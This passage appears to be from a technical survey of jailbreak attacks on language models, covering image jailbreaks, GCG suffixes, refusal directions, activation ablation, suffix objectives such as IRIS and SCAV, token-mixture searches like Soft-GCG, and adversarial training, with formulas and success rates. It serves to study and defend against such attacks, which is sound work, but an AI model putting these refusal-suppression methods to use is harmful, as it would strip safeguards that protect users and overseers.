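Some commercial interfaces accept images as well as text. In a common design, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts these into vectors that the language model processes alongside the token embeddings. Someone who uploads an image indirectly controls some of the model's input vectors. An attacker with a copy of the model can adjust the pixels by gradient descent, as an embedding attack adjusts the vectors themselves, but can produce only vectors that some image maps to.

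An attacker needs white-box access to find a jailbreak image but not to use it, so attacking a closed model requires an image that was optimized on a substitute model and still works on the target. In 2024, teams led by Schaeffer and Rando independently found that image jailbreaks almost never transferred between vision-language models. According to Gupta and colleagues, one of the teams failed even with images optimized on eight models at once.

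Gupta and colleagues trace this failure to transfer to the projector. After this step, no two of the models they compared had similar vectors for the same images. When they optimized the projected vectors directly against the language model instead of optimizing the image, the attack transferred to other models. An ordinary user cannot do this, because uploaded images must pass through the projector. Their results cover only models with a separate projector, and models trained on text and images together from the start may behave differently.

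Transfer is much less of an obstacle if the service runs a known open-weight model, because the attacker can optimize an image on an identical copy. If the operator has fine-tuned the model, the results on the 13 related Llama models suggest that an attack built on the original might still work, although that experiment used free input vectors rather than images.

Some retrieval systems offer a similar route because they compress documents into vectors and pass these to the language model in place of the text. Anyone who can add a document to the collection can influence the vectors, but only within the range the compressor can produce. Sudakov and colleagues also point to systems in which language models exchange intermediate activations or cached internal states directly. An attacker who controls one model in such a system could send the others arbitrary vectors without access to their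 weights.

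## What does each attack reveal about how refusal works?

A GCG suffix is readable text, but its words make no sense together, so reading it doesn't explain why the model complies. Researchers have to find out what it changes inside the model. In an attack on hidden activations, they make the change themselves by adding or removing a refusal direction, a list of thousands of numbers that nobody can read. They can then see what happens to refusals, but they still don't know whether the model itself uses that direction when it refuses.

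### The effect of a suffix on the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues examined one GCG suffix that works on many requests to Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions that the model refuses, each alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The similarity was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with a random suffix. With the GCG suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

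They then looked for the parts of the model responsible. An attention step consists of several heads, each with its own weights on the earlier tokens. Projecting a head's output onto the refusal direction measures how much the head contributes directly to that direction. Adding the suffix greatly reduced the contributions of the eight heads that normally contributed most, and shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix.

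This experiment shows what changes when a suffix works, but Arditi and colleagues did not restore the refusal direction to see whether the refusals came back. They also stress that they studied only one suffix on one model. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) nevertheless cites the result as showing that GCG suffixes in general succeed by suppressing this direction, with the same effect as directional ablation. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues provide better support for the general claim, though it is still correlational. They tested 10,000 suffixes per model on four models and found that a larger drop along the direction was associated with more success.

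Ablation removes the refusal direction at every token position, whereas a suffix can't change the activations of the request's own tokens, because it comes after them and each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) finds that the model builds up a refusal most actively at the token right after the key harmful words. If the request continues past those words, the suffix can't affect that token. It can only change how much of the information there reaches the reply.

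### How a suffix takes over the attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif tested this flow of information in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They took 1,000 successful GCG attacks on Gemma 2 2B and blocked the attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time, in all layers. Almost every attack failed when they blocked the link to the template tokens between the request and the reply, but attacks failed only occasionally when they blocked the other links.

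Part of this result follows from how the model is built. The model computes the first token of its reply at the last template token, so the suffix can influence it only through the template. When that link is blocked, the reply starts as if the suffix were absent, usually with a refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with replies that already began with an affirmative phrase. Although later reply tokens could still attend to the suffix directly, blocking the link stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

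They also tried the reverse. For 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failure and one success on the same instruction, they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though their prompts were unchanged. Copying the outputs at the first few reply tokens as well helped a little more.

To measure how strongly a suffix influences the template tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues define a dominance score. Let y be the total attention output at the last template token in some layer, and y_T the part of it that comes from a group of tokens T. The score is

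D_T = (y_T · y) / (y · y)

The groups' scores add up to 1. If y = (3, 4), where the suffix contributes (3, 3) and the instruction contributes (0, 1), the suffix scores 21/25 = 0.84 and the instruction scores 0.16.

In one example, the instruction's influence began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other added text, including formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak.

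Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between the two peaked at 0.55 in layer 20, so dominance accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank. The trend also appeared among attacks the model refused, so high dominance is not just a by-product of success.

The strongest evidence that this mechanism matters comes from an experiment that weakened it. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens by attention score, and cut the top 1% to a tenth of their size. GCG's success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while MMLU scores fell by at most one point.

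These results fit those of Arditi and colleagues. If the heads that write the refusal direction normally read the harmful instruction, a suffix that draws their attention away will weaken the refusal signal. But the dominance score measures only the size of the suffix's contribution. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open which directions the suffix amplifies and what the MLPs do.

### Do different jailbreaks share a mechanism?

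In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) compared GCG with other jailbreaks, such as role-play and requests split into pieces. For each type, they computed a jailbreak vector by averaging the difference between a model's activations on requests with and without the jailbreak. They then subtracted this vector from the model's activations during attacks that had previously succeeded, mostly attacks of other types.

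This stopped nearly all of the attacks. The vector computed from GCG's meaningless suffixes stopped every attack on the three models where it was tested. A random vector of the same length stopped only 29% to 43% of them.

The result does not show that all jailbreaks work the same way. Any vector that pushes a model towards refusal could counteract many kinds of attack, and subtracting the vectors also lowered Qwen's MMLU score by up to 16 points. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery therefore removed one likely common factor, harmfulness. They computed a harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless questions, removed this component from each jailbreak vector, and repeated the test. The table gives the average share of attacks that still succeeded.

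| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Without the harmfulness component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

On the Vicuna and Qwen models, much of the shared effect came from harmfulness, but the remaining vector still did better than a random one. On MPT, removing harmfulness made almost no difference, so the jailbreaks must have had something else in common.

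The drop in the harmfulness signal is also a poor predictor of how often a jailbreak succeeds. Requests for poems lowered the signal more than most other jailbreaks did, but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A role-play prompt called "evil confidant" lowered it less on Qwen and succeeded 96% of the time. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery suggest that a model may detect that a request is harmful and still not refuse, for example because its training to follow instructions takes precedence.

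*HARC* (2026) supports this. It measures harmfulness and refusal as separate directions and finds that they are nearly perpendicular at the layer where they differ most. While the model reads the prompt, the role-play jailbreak DAN suppresses the refusal signal but leaves the harmfulness signal intact. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppresses both. PAIR turns the harmfulness signal negative while the refusal signal is active. Under DAN and PAIR, both signals return strongly during the reply, but too late to change the outcome.

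The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single direction controls refusal. It also shows that the names of these directions matter. Arditi and colleagues and Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery both subtract activations on harmless requests from activations on harmful ones, but one team calls the result refusal and the other harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". They also note that Zou and colleagues had found earlier that suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Their finding and Zou's could both be correct if a suffix stops the model from refusing while the model still represents the request as harmful.

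### When suppressing the direction makes little difference

In *Furina*, Wu, Zhang and Gao (2026) tested the role of the refusal direction in how Llama-2-7B-Chat responds to requests of varying difficulty. They rewrote harmful requests in four increasingly drastic ways, from replacing a few words to embedding the request in a scholarly context. They then suppressed the refusal component in the last four layers while the model wrote its reply. They counted an attack as successful if any of eight sampled replies was unsafe.

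| Version of the request | Refusal signal, before → after suppression | Success rate, before → after suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.57 → 0.19 | 1% → 4% |
| Minor rewrite | 0.56 → 0.19 | 0% → 5% |
| Moderate rewrite | 0.53 → 0.19 | 1% → 5% |
| Strong rewrite | 0.44 → 0.17 | 19% → 22% |
| Scholarly context | 0.09 → 0.04 | 42% → 42% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the direction matters most near the boundary between refusing and complying, but does not determine success alone. They call their evidence partially causal. The gains of three to five points are small compared with the 79.9% that the weight edit reached on the same model without a system prompt, though the two were tested on different requests. One likely reason for the gap is that the weight edit removes the direction throughout the model, while a change to the last four layers comes after most of the computation.

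Another reason may be that about a third of the signal remained. *Silencing the Guardrails* (2026) describes an attack that removes a refusal subspace to an adjustable degree. Partial removal had little effect, and the attack's success rate rose steeply only when removal was almost complete. The paper attributes this to redundant features that let the model recover its refusal.

For requests in a scholarly context, there was hardly any signal left to suppress, so the unchanged success rate is not surprising. But 58% of these requests still produced no unsafe reply in eight attempts, which does need explaining. The model may have another way to refuse, or it may have answered the scholarly question harmlessly, which the judge would count as safe.

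### One direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction is enough to stop most refusals, but this doesn't mean that only one direction can do so. Wollschläger and colleagues extended their gradient method to search for a whole set of refusal directions at once. They train perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N so that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with all λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

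works as a refusal direction. Such a set is called a concept cone. The λ values can't be negative because adding −b₁ would weaken refusal instead of strengthening it. (For ablation the sign makes no difference, since removing the component along r also removes the component along −r.)

Researchers found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported more dimensions than smaller ones. At every size, though, more of the sampled directions worked badly as the number of dimensions grew. In Gemma 2 2B, trying a few directions from the cone on each request and keeping the best result succeeded more often than sampling the same number of replies with one direction.

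Finding a cone of refusal directions does not prove that the model has several separate refusal mechanisms, because two perpendicular directions can be steps in the same process. Suppose r and v are perpendicular, an activation has a component of 4 along r and 2 along v, and the next layer adds half the r component to v. The v component then becomes 4. Removing r first would leave the v component at 2. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. When they trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

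They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. They added a penalty to the training loss for violating this condition and still found several directions that stopped refusals far more often than random ones, though each new direction worked less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose with each additional direction ablated, and ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the difference in means alone.

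This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, particularly because ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no improvement. It is not conclusive, because the penalty makes the directions only approximately independent, and Wollschläger and colleagues checked this at a single token position. They also trained all the directions on the same target answers, which they had produced with the difference-in-means direction.

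A simple threshold could explain why removing any one of several directions can stop refusals and adding any one can cause them. Suppose a model refuses when the signals along two directions add up to more than 5, and a harmful request produces 3 of each. Removing either signal leaves 3, so the model complies. Adding 6 of either signal to a harmless request makes the model refuse. Experiments that test one direction at a time would then succeed for both, even though the model uses the two together.

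The number of directions also depends on training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to refuse while its known refusal directions are ablated, then finding the next direction and repeating. After ten rounds, ablating all ten directions raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%, so the model must have been able to refuse without any of them.

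The single-neuron result seems to make the mechanism even smaller than one direction, but it fits the direction account quite well. If a neuron has the value h, its MLP adds h · w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. Fixing the neuron at m therefore changes the stream by

(m − h) · w

This shifts the activations along one direction at one layer, whereas the less successful attacks change single entries of the residual stream and therefore only a small part of such a direction.

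Kazemi and colleagues also found evidence that these neurons contribute to normal processing. The neuron they found in Llama-3.1-8B fires at the template tokens after a question about murdering someone, but not after one about "a murder of crows", a flock of birds. Its value alone distinguished harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as a dedicated safety classifier. In four Qwen models, the neuron already largely separated the two kinds of prompt before alignment training, which suggests that this training connected an existing signal to refusal.

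But these neurons respond to something narrower than refusal. In ordinary text, several of the Qwen neurons respond most strongly to sexual or age-restricted material, while the one in Llama-3.1-70B responds to organized crime. Kazemi and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Joad and colleagues that different categories of refusal have different directions, but that these all control refusal in much the same way.

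### Why an attack need not use the model's own mechanism

An attack can stop refusals through a route that the model never uses on normal text, so its success does not necessarily show how the model refuses. In tests by Gu and colleagues, random noise at a middle layer ended many refusals, even though a random vector is not the model's representation of refusal.

The risk is greater when an optimizer chooses the vector. For example, a toy model's activation has two numbers, a and b, and the model refuses when a + 2b is above 3. Harmless requests have the activation (0, 0) and harmful ones (6, 0), so the difference in means points along a. Gradient descent instead finds (0.45, 0.89), the direction that changes a + 2b fastest. That direction is mostly b, which doesn't vary in normal use.

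| Test | Direction of a | Optimized direction | Direction of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it from a harmful request | (0, 0), complies | (4.8, −2.4), complies | (6, 0), refuses |
| Add 4 units to a harmless request | (4, 0), refuses | (1.8, 3.6), refuses | (0, 4), refuses |
| Remove it from a harmless request | No change | No change | No change |

The addition test is the weakest of the three because even b passes it. Adding a vector can put the model into a state that no text would produce. Ablation is stricter because it can only remove a component that is already there, so b alone fails. b also passes the side-effect test on harmless requests, which rules out changes that simply damage the model.

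The optimized direction passes all three tests. Removing it leaves most of the harmful signal in place (4.8 out of 6) but stops the refusal by pushing b to −2.4, a value that never occurs normally. A direction can therefore pass all the usual tests for a refusal direction and still work mainly through a part of the model that normal requests do not affect.

This problem affects the difference in means less because it comes from differences between real requests. It can still mix refusal with anything else that distinguishes the two groups, such as topic. For directions trained by gradient descent, researchers also need to check whether normal text changes the activations along them. Wollschläger and colleagues trained GCG suffixes to weaken one of their independent directions, and 36% of these attacks succeeded. This shows that text can change the activations along that direction, but not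 that normal text does, because the suffixes were optimized for this effect.

The single-neuron attack raises the same concern. Kazemi and colleagues included zero among the constants they tried, but for the two largest models the best constant was far from zero and opposite in sign to the neuron's response to harmful requests. They acknowledge that such constants can push the neuron far outside its normal range. The neuron's normal behavior suggests that it detects harm, and the attack shows that an extreme value stops refusals. Neither result shows that the model would comply if the neuron were just set to zero.

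Comparing a model before and after safety training can link a direction more closely to the refusal mechanism. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to resist jailbreaks and averaged the resulting changes in its activations. Adding this average change to the original model's activations made it refuse almost all jailbreak prompts, while subtracting it from the trained model's activations made that model comply with most of them. When the change was added at moderate strength, the model refused almost no harmless prompts, but at the highest strength it refused about 21% of them. The direction reflects a change that training made, but the test doesn't show that it is the only change that matters.

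Average results can also hide large differences between individual prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, added difference-in-means vectors to Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behavior and attitudes of AI assistants. The vectors made the intended answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

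Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions and the two groups of activations overlapped little. Activations for harmful and harmless requests are often easy to separate, so refusal may be one of the easier behaviors to steer. Braun and colleagues tested only one model and did not test free-form replies, so their failure rates may not apply to refusal.

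Vectors computed for the same behavior from seven different prompt formats steered about equally well, but the cosine similarity between pairs of them ranged from 0.86 down to 0.07, which is almost perpendicular. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a vector is the direction the model itself uses.

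## Can a suffix be made to do what an activation attack does?

A suffix can weaken the same refusal signal that an activation attack removes, but it almost certainly can't produce exactly the same activations, and it usually prevents fewer refusals. Researchers have combined the two kinds of attack in two ways. Some search for a suffix that changes an internal quantity, such as the refusal direction, instead of one that makes the model start its reply by agreeing. Others still try to get that agreeing start, but they search over mixtures of tokens, much as an embedding attack searches over vectors, and then convert the result back into real tokens.

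### What text cannot reproduce

A model accepts a huge but finite number of prompts, so the activations that text can produce at a given layer are separate points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of them almost always gives an activation that no prompt can produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that this happens with probability one for random vectors and difference-in-means vectors. Even a vector chosen to match another prompt's activation at one token fails to match it at the next.

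The proof covers only exact equality, so some prompt might still come close, and it ignores rounding on real hardware. Mishra and colleagues therefore also tried to find matching prompts for three small models. Their search, which tests every vocabulary token at each position, recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations. With steered activations, it found no match even for the first token. Prefix tuning, which trains vectors directly instead of choosing text, also failed to reproduce the steered activations.

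A prompt can have the same effect as steering without producing the same activations. When Mishra and colleagues placed 32 or 64 examples of compliance before a request, a small Llama model began to comply, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. In another test, a simple text attack that gets the model to start its reply compliantly raised the success rate on Llama-3-8B from 3.8% to 92.8%, compared with 99.0% for steering. These rates come from phrase matching, which checks whether the model refused but not whether its answers were harmful.

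### Aiming a suffix at the refusal direction

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, add the refusal direction to the loss of an ordinary suffix search. Their objective, IRIS, is

L = −(1 − β) · log p(target | request and suffix) + β · Σ (r̂ · h)²

The sum runs over the activations h of the last input token at every layer, and β sets the balance between the two terms. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a suffix reduced a request's component along r̂ from 3.4 to 1.2, which would lower its contribution to this sum from 11.56 to 1.44. The target also differs from GCG's. Huang and colleagues first ablate the refusal direction and record the model's answer, then search for a suffix that makes the unmodified model give that answer.

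GCG succeeded against Llama 3 2% of the time with its usual loss and 58% with IRIS, using a separate suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests. IRIS still reached 50% with a standard affirmative opening as its target, so most of the gain came from the refusal term. Combining the refusal term with the target term worked better than using the refusal term alone.

The best-known IRIS results are on closed models. A single universal suffix built on Llama 3 succeeded on 88% of HarmBench requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo, 73% to GPT-4o-mini and 43% to o1-mini, all now old models. AutoDAN, not GCG, produced this suffix, starting from a handwritten jailbreak. A test on 50 new AdvBench requests separates the effect of the objective from that of the search. The table gives success rates in percent.

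| Search and objective | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, usual objective | 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GCG, IRIS | 86 | 30 | 22 | 22 |
| AutoDAN, usual objective | 72 | 14 | 56 | 60 |
| AutoDAN, IRIS | 90 | 52 | 76 | 86 |

IRIS improved both GCG and AutoDAN on all four models. But on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, AutoDAN with its usual objective beat GCG with IRIS by more than 30 points, so AutoDAN and its handwritten starting prompt also account for much of the headline success rates.

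Huang and colleagues built 50 suffixes, each using a single request, and kept the one that worked on the most training requests. They define this suffix separately for each pair of source and target models, so the selection may have used replies from the closed models. An attacker without those replies might do worse.

GCG weakens the refusal signal as a by-product of making the target opening likely, even without a refusal term in its loss. In *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025) tracked the average change in activations during GCG searches on Llama 2. The change after 100 steps had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the change after 500 steps, so the search kept to nearly the same direction.

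### Classifiers and other internal targets

The prompt version of SCAV uses a classifier instead of a fixed direction. If e is the last-layer activation for the plain request and e_S the activation with the attack prompt S added, Xu, Huang and colleagues minimize

P(e_S) · ‖e_S − e‖

P is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the request is malicious, and the second factor keeps the change small to preserve the quality of the reply. SCAV's activation attack instead fixes a threshold for P and calculates the smallest change to the activation that reaches it. An attacker using text can't do this, because they can't set the activation directly and don't know which thresholds a prompt can reach.

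The product is also zero if the prompt changes nothing. This is unlikely in practice because the search starts from long jailbreak prompts. In the benchmark comparison above, using this objective with AutoDAN's search raised the share of useful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat by 30 points, well above the share for GCG.

Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, generalize the idea. Their method, subspace rerouting, adapts GCG's token search to move activations into a region where the model normally accepts requests. It minimizes

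L = Σ αₖ · dₖ(eₖ, Eₖ)

where eₖ is the activation at the k-th chosen layer, Eₖ the target region there, dₖ a measure of the distance between them and αₖ a weight. Since the loss doesn't depend on the reply, each pass can stop at the last chosen layer, which saves compute.

They tried three kinds of target. The first is the harmless side of a linear classifier, as in SCAV. The second is a chosen value for the component along the refusal direction, which can be zero, as after ablation, or negative. The first two were nearly the same because the trained classifier's weights pointed almost exactly along the refusal direction. The third is an attention pattern in which the heads responsible for refusal attend to the suffix instead of the harmful words. This target worked less well and required targeting the three or four most important heads together.

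Subspace rerouting succeeded on 80% to 95% of requests to Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with one to three billion parameters, within minutes or seconds. Winninger and colleagues found it almost as effective as steering the activations directly. They measured success with phrase matching and a language-model judge and checked unclear cases by hand, so these rates are more reliable than those from phrase matching alone, but they are weak evidence about larger models.

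A suffix optimized toward an internal target can also fail to produce a harmful answer. Many suffixes made the models discuss bombs but then write a harmless Python class named "Bomb". Winninger and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's training data, which consisted largely of hacking requests.

### Two opposite conclusions from Activation-Guided GCG

Activation-Guided GCG drops the affirmative opening and uses GCG's search only to reduce the component along the refusal direction. Its inventors tested five versions of this loss on Llama-2-7B-Chat to find out where in the model refusal happens, and they have published opposite answers. The ICLR 2026 page for *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives* reports that suppressing refusal at one layer and position works best, and infers that refusal is localized. *Optimizing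 Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, July 2026) reports that suppressing it everywhere works best, and suggests that refusal is distributed. Cakar and colleagues had already published the second conclusion in June, in the proceedings of an AAAI symposium.

*Improving GCG* (Kehe, Cakar and Guan, 2025), an earlier course paper by the same three researchers, has the same ranking as the ICLR page and gives the scores and formulas behind it. The table compares the course paper's success rates on new requests, in percent, with those in the July version.

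| Loss | 2025, phrase matching | 2026, phrase matching | 2026, HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one position | 82 | 84 | 4 |
| One layer, one position, pushed below zero | 82 | 81 | 3 |
| One layer, all positions | 71 | 81 | 1 |
| All layers, one position | 74 | 76 | 0 |
| All layers, all positions | 75 | 91 | 1 |
| GCG's usual loss | 76 | 76 | 0 |
| No suffix | 39 | 39 | 0 |
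| Directional ablation, no suffix | 98 | 98 | 62 |

At least two things changed between the versions. In the 2025 version, the losses that cover all layers used a separate refusal direction for each layer, while in the 2026 version they used the best layer's direction at every layer. The 2025 version also trained its activation-guided suffixes on requests from the dataset of Arditi and colleagues and its GCG suffixes on AdvBench, while the 2026 version used AdvBench for both.

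The loss for one layer and all positions has the same formula in both versions, yet its score rose by 10 points. This rise must come from the different training requests, a difference in how the team obtained the direction, or chance. The same factors could explain much of the 16-point rise for the loss that covers all layers and positions. The loss for all layers and one position did switch to the shared direction, but its score rose by only 2 points.

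Each score comes from a single suffix, so chance could affect it a great deal. When Huang and colleagues ran GCG with ten random seeds, the resulting suffixes differed considerably in how many requests they worked on.

More seriously, these suffixes hardly ever produced harmful answers. Phrase matching counted 39% of replies as successes even without a suffix. With the activation-guided suffixes, the HarmBench classifier counted at most 4% as successes in 2026 and 6% in 2025, compared with 62% and 56% for ablation. The 2026 ranking also depends on the classifier. The loss for one layer and position scored 4% and the loss for all layers and positions 1% with HarmBench's classifier, but 6% and 9% with Llama Guard.

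The evidence therefore supports neither conclusion about where refusal happens. It does suggest that, after 200 search steps, optimizing some of these losses leads to responses without refusal phrases more often than optimizing GCG's usual loss. Even a reliable ranking would mainly show which loss is easiest to optimize, and Cakar and colleagues acknowledge that the broadest loss may simply provide a richer gradient. The losses over all positions also include the request's tokens, which a suffix can't affect.

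The suffixes did not reproduce the effect of ablation inside the model. Kehe and colleagues measured the distance between the model's activations with each suffix and its activations on the plain request with ablation. The distance was about 390 for the suffix optimized with the loss at one layer and position, and 430 for the GCG suffix. The plain request without ablation was closer, at 360. The suffixes also changed much besides the refusal component.

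### Searching over mixtures of tokens

The other kind of hybrid leaves GCG's goal alone and changes the search. At each suffix position, the attacker gives every vocabulary token a share, with the shares adding up to 1, and feeds the model the corresponding mixture of embeddings:

e = Σ p_v · e_v

Here p_v is the share of token v and e_v is its embedding. Gradient descent can adjust the shares smoothly, and each step needs only one forward and one backward pass, as in an embedding attack. But the finished suffix must consist of real tokens, and the loss usually rises when the attacker converts the mixture to tokens. This rise is the rounding gap, which Cakar and colleagues call the projection gap.

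Suppose that embeddings are single numbers, with "lamp" at 0, "river" at 4 and "seven" at 2.5, and that the loss is (e − 2)². An equal mixture of "lamp" and "river" gives e = 2 and a loss of 0. Rounding it to either word raises the loss to 4. Of the three words, "seven" has the lowest loss, 0.25, but a search that has already reached zero won't move there because that would raise the loss.

The gap can be worse for free vectors, which need not lie near any token. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) notes that the embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues produces vectors that an attacker cannot convert into usable suffixes.

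PEZ and GBDA, the two relaxations that did much worse than GCG in 2023, handle rounding differently. GBDA optimizes a distribution over tokens and samples from it at the end, so a good mixture can still produce a bad suffix. PEZ keeps free vectors but rounds them to the nearest tokens each time it computes the loss. It then uses the gradient at the rounded vectors to update the unrounded ones, although that gradient is accurate only for small changes around the rounded vectors. GCG compares the exact losses of many real suffixes before each change. Neither PEZ nor GBDA does this, which is probably a large part of why they did worse.

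A result from *Claudini* is consistent with this explanation for PEZ. One of its AI-designed variants of ADC used a straight-through estimator, which, like PEZ, computes the loss on rounded tokens and passes the gradient to the continuous values. That variant had a loss of 11.9 without tuning, while another ADC variant reached 0.54 after tuning, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Does Soft-GCG close the rounding gap?

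Soft-GCG, which Cakar and colleagues introduce in the same paper, makes the mixture gradually turn into real tokens during the search. It computes the shares at each position as

p = softmax((φ + g) / τ)

The search adjusts φ, which holds one score per vocabulary token. The random noise g helps the search avoid getting stuck, and the temperature τ controls how evenly the shares are spread. Without noise, if two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, the first gets a share of 73% at τ = 1 and more than 99.99% at τ = 0.1. Soft-GCG starts with a high temperature and lowers it, so towards the end the input at each position is almost a single token. In the example with three words, the equal mixture would no longer be possible, and "seven" would have the lowest loss. Finally, Soft-GCG keeps the token with the highest score at each position.

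On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes and GCG took 81 minutes on the same hardware, a speedup of about 33 times. The course paper reported a speedup of 43 times for a shorter Soft-GCG run. These speedups are plausible because Soft-GCG avoids GCG's testing of many candidates at each step. Soft-GCG spends most of its time loading the model, so the speedup for the search alone may be even larger.

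Soft-GCG's higher success rate is less certain. The course paper found it about equal to GCG, while the later paper found it more successful in longer runs. Both papers measured success by phrase matching and used only one suffix per configuration in their main runs. In the Activation-Guided GCG experiments on the same model, GCG scored 76% by phrase matching but 0% with the HarmBench classifier, so a higher phrase-matching score may not mean more harmful answers.

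Cakar and colleagues got better results by using more of a fixed number of steps for Soft-GCG, and GCG steps were unnecessary. They had expected to need some at the end to repair the damage from rounding. The result suggests that lowering the temperature closes much of the gap, at least on this model. On the Gemma 3 family, the success rate fell from 58% with one billion parameters to 34% with four billion and 0% with twelve billion. The attack succeeded every time on the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, but the model's replies were incoherent.

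A relaxation called ADC worked before Soft-GCG did. It starts from dense mixtures of tokens and gradually makes them sparse. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) used it to jailbreak several open models in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*.

### Objective, optimizer or tokens?

The objective is a major obstacle for suffix attacks, at least on Llama 3. IRIS changed the objective but kept GCG's search and the restriction to real tokens, and it raised the success rate from 2% to 58%. Replacing AutoDAN's objective with SCAV's gave a smaller but still large gain on Llama 2. However, Activation-Guided GCG also used an objective based on hidden activations, and it failed. It may have failed because it drops the affirmative target, which IRIS keeps. The two studies also used different models, and IRIS built a suffix for each request while Activation-Guided GCG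 built one for all requests.

The optimizer also affects how well a suffix attack works. *Claudini* compares optimizers given the same objective, suffix length and compute. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the best method that Claude designed, a variant of ADC, reached a loss of 0.26 on new random targets, compared with 2.45 for a strong published method after automatic tuning. Claude's methods also improved real attacks, raising the success rate from 47.5% to 80% against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best methods in those attacks swapped tokens, so relaxing the tokens is not always better.

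Huang and colleagues found another sign that GCG misses good suffixes. On Llama 2, suffixes built for individual requests succeeded on 34% of them, but the best single suffix of the 50 succeeded on 88%. So for many requests, GCG had failed to find an effective suffix that existed. The objective may be partly responsible, because a suffix with a higher loss can still get a harmful answer.

The remaining difference is the restriction to tokens, whose effect is harder to isolate. SCAV got about twice as many useful answers by changing activations as by changing text, but this gap also reflects an imperfect search and a somewhat different objective. Activation attacks can also change the activations at the request's own tokens, which a suffix can't do even if it consists of free vectors. Training free vectors in the suffix position with the IRIS loss would help to separate these causes. If they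 did much better than real tokens, the cause would be the token restriction or the difficulty of searching over tokens. If they did no better, the limit would be where a suffix can act.

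## Does resistance to one attack mean resistance to the other?

Training a model to resist small changes to its vectors usually makes GCG less successful too, but it protects less reliably against attacks written in fluent language. Resistance to GCG is weak evidence of resistance to activation attacks. A model can refuse harmful requests under almost every suffix that GCG finds and still comply once an attacker can change its vectors without limit.

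Activation attacks need much less compute than a suffix search, so developers want to use them in place of suffix attacks during training. Developers also want to use them to estimate how a model will respond to prompts nobody has written yet.

### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training combines two nested problems. If θ stands for the model's weights, x for a request and δ for the attacker's change to it, the aim is

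min over θ of the average over x of [ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ; θ) ]

The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the result. Developers repeat both steps because each weight update can make old attacks useless. *MixAT* (2025) describes a training method that combines text attacks and vector attacks. It reports that when all the training attacks came from the original Llama 3 8B model, at least one test attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests, compared with 25% when training kept generating new attacks.

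For chat models, Mazeika and colleagues use a loss with three parts:

L = −log p(refusal | attacked request) − log(1 − p(harmful reply | attacked request)) − log p(normal answer | ordinary request)

The first two parts make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. The third keeps the model useful. Without it, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

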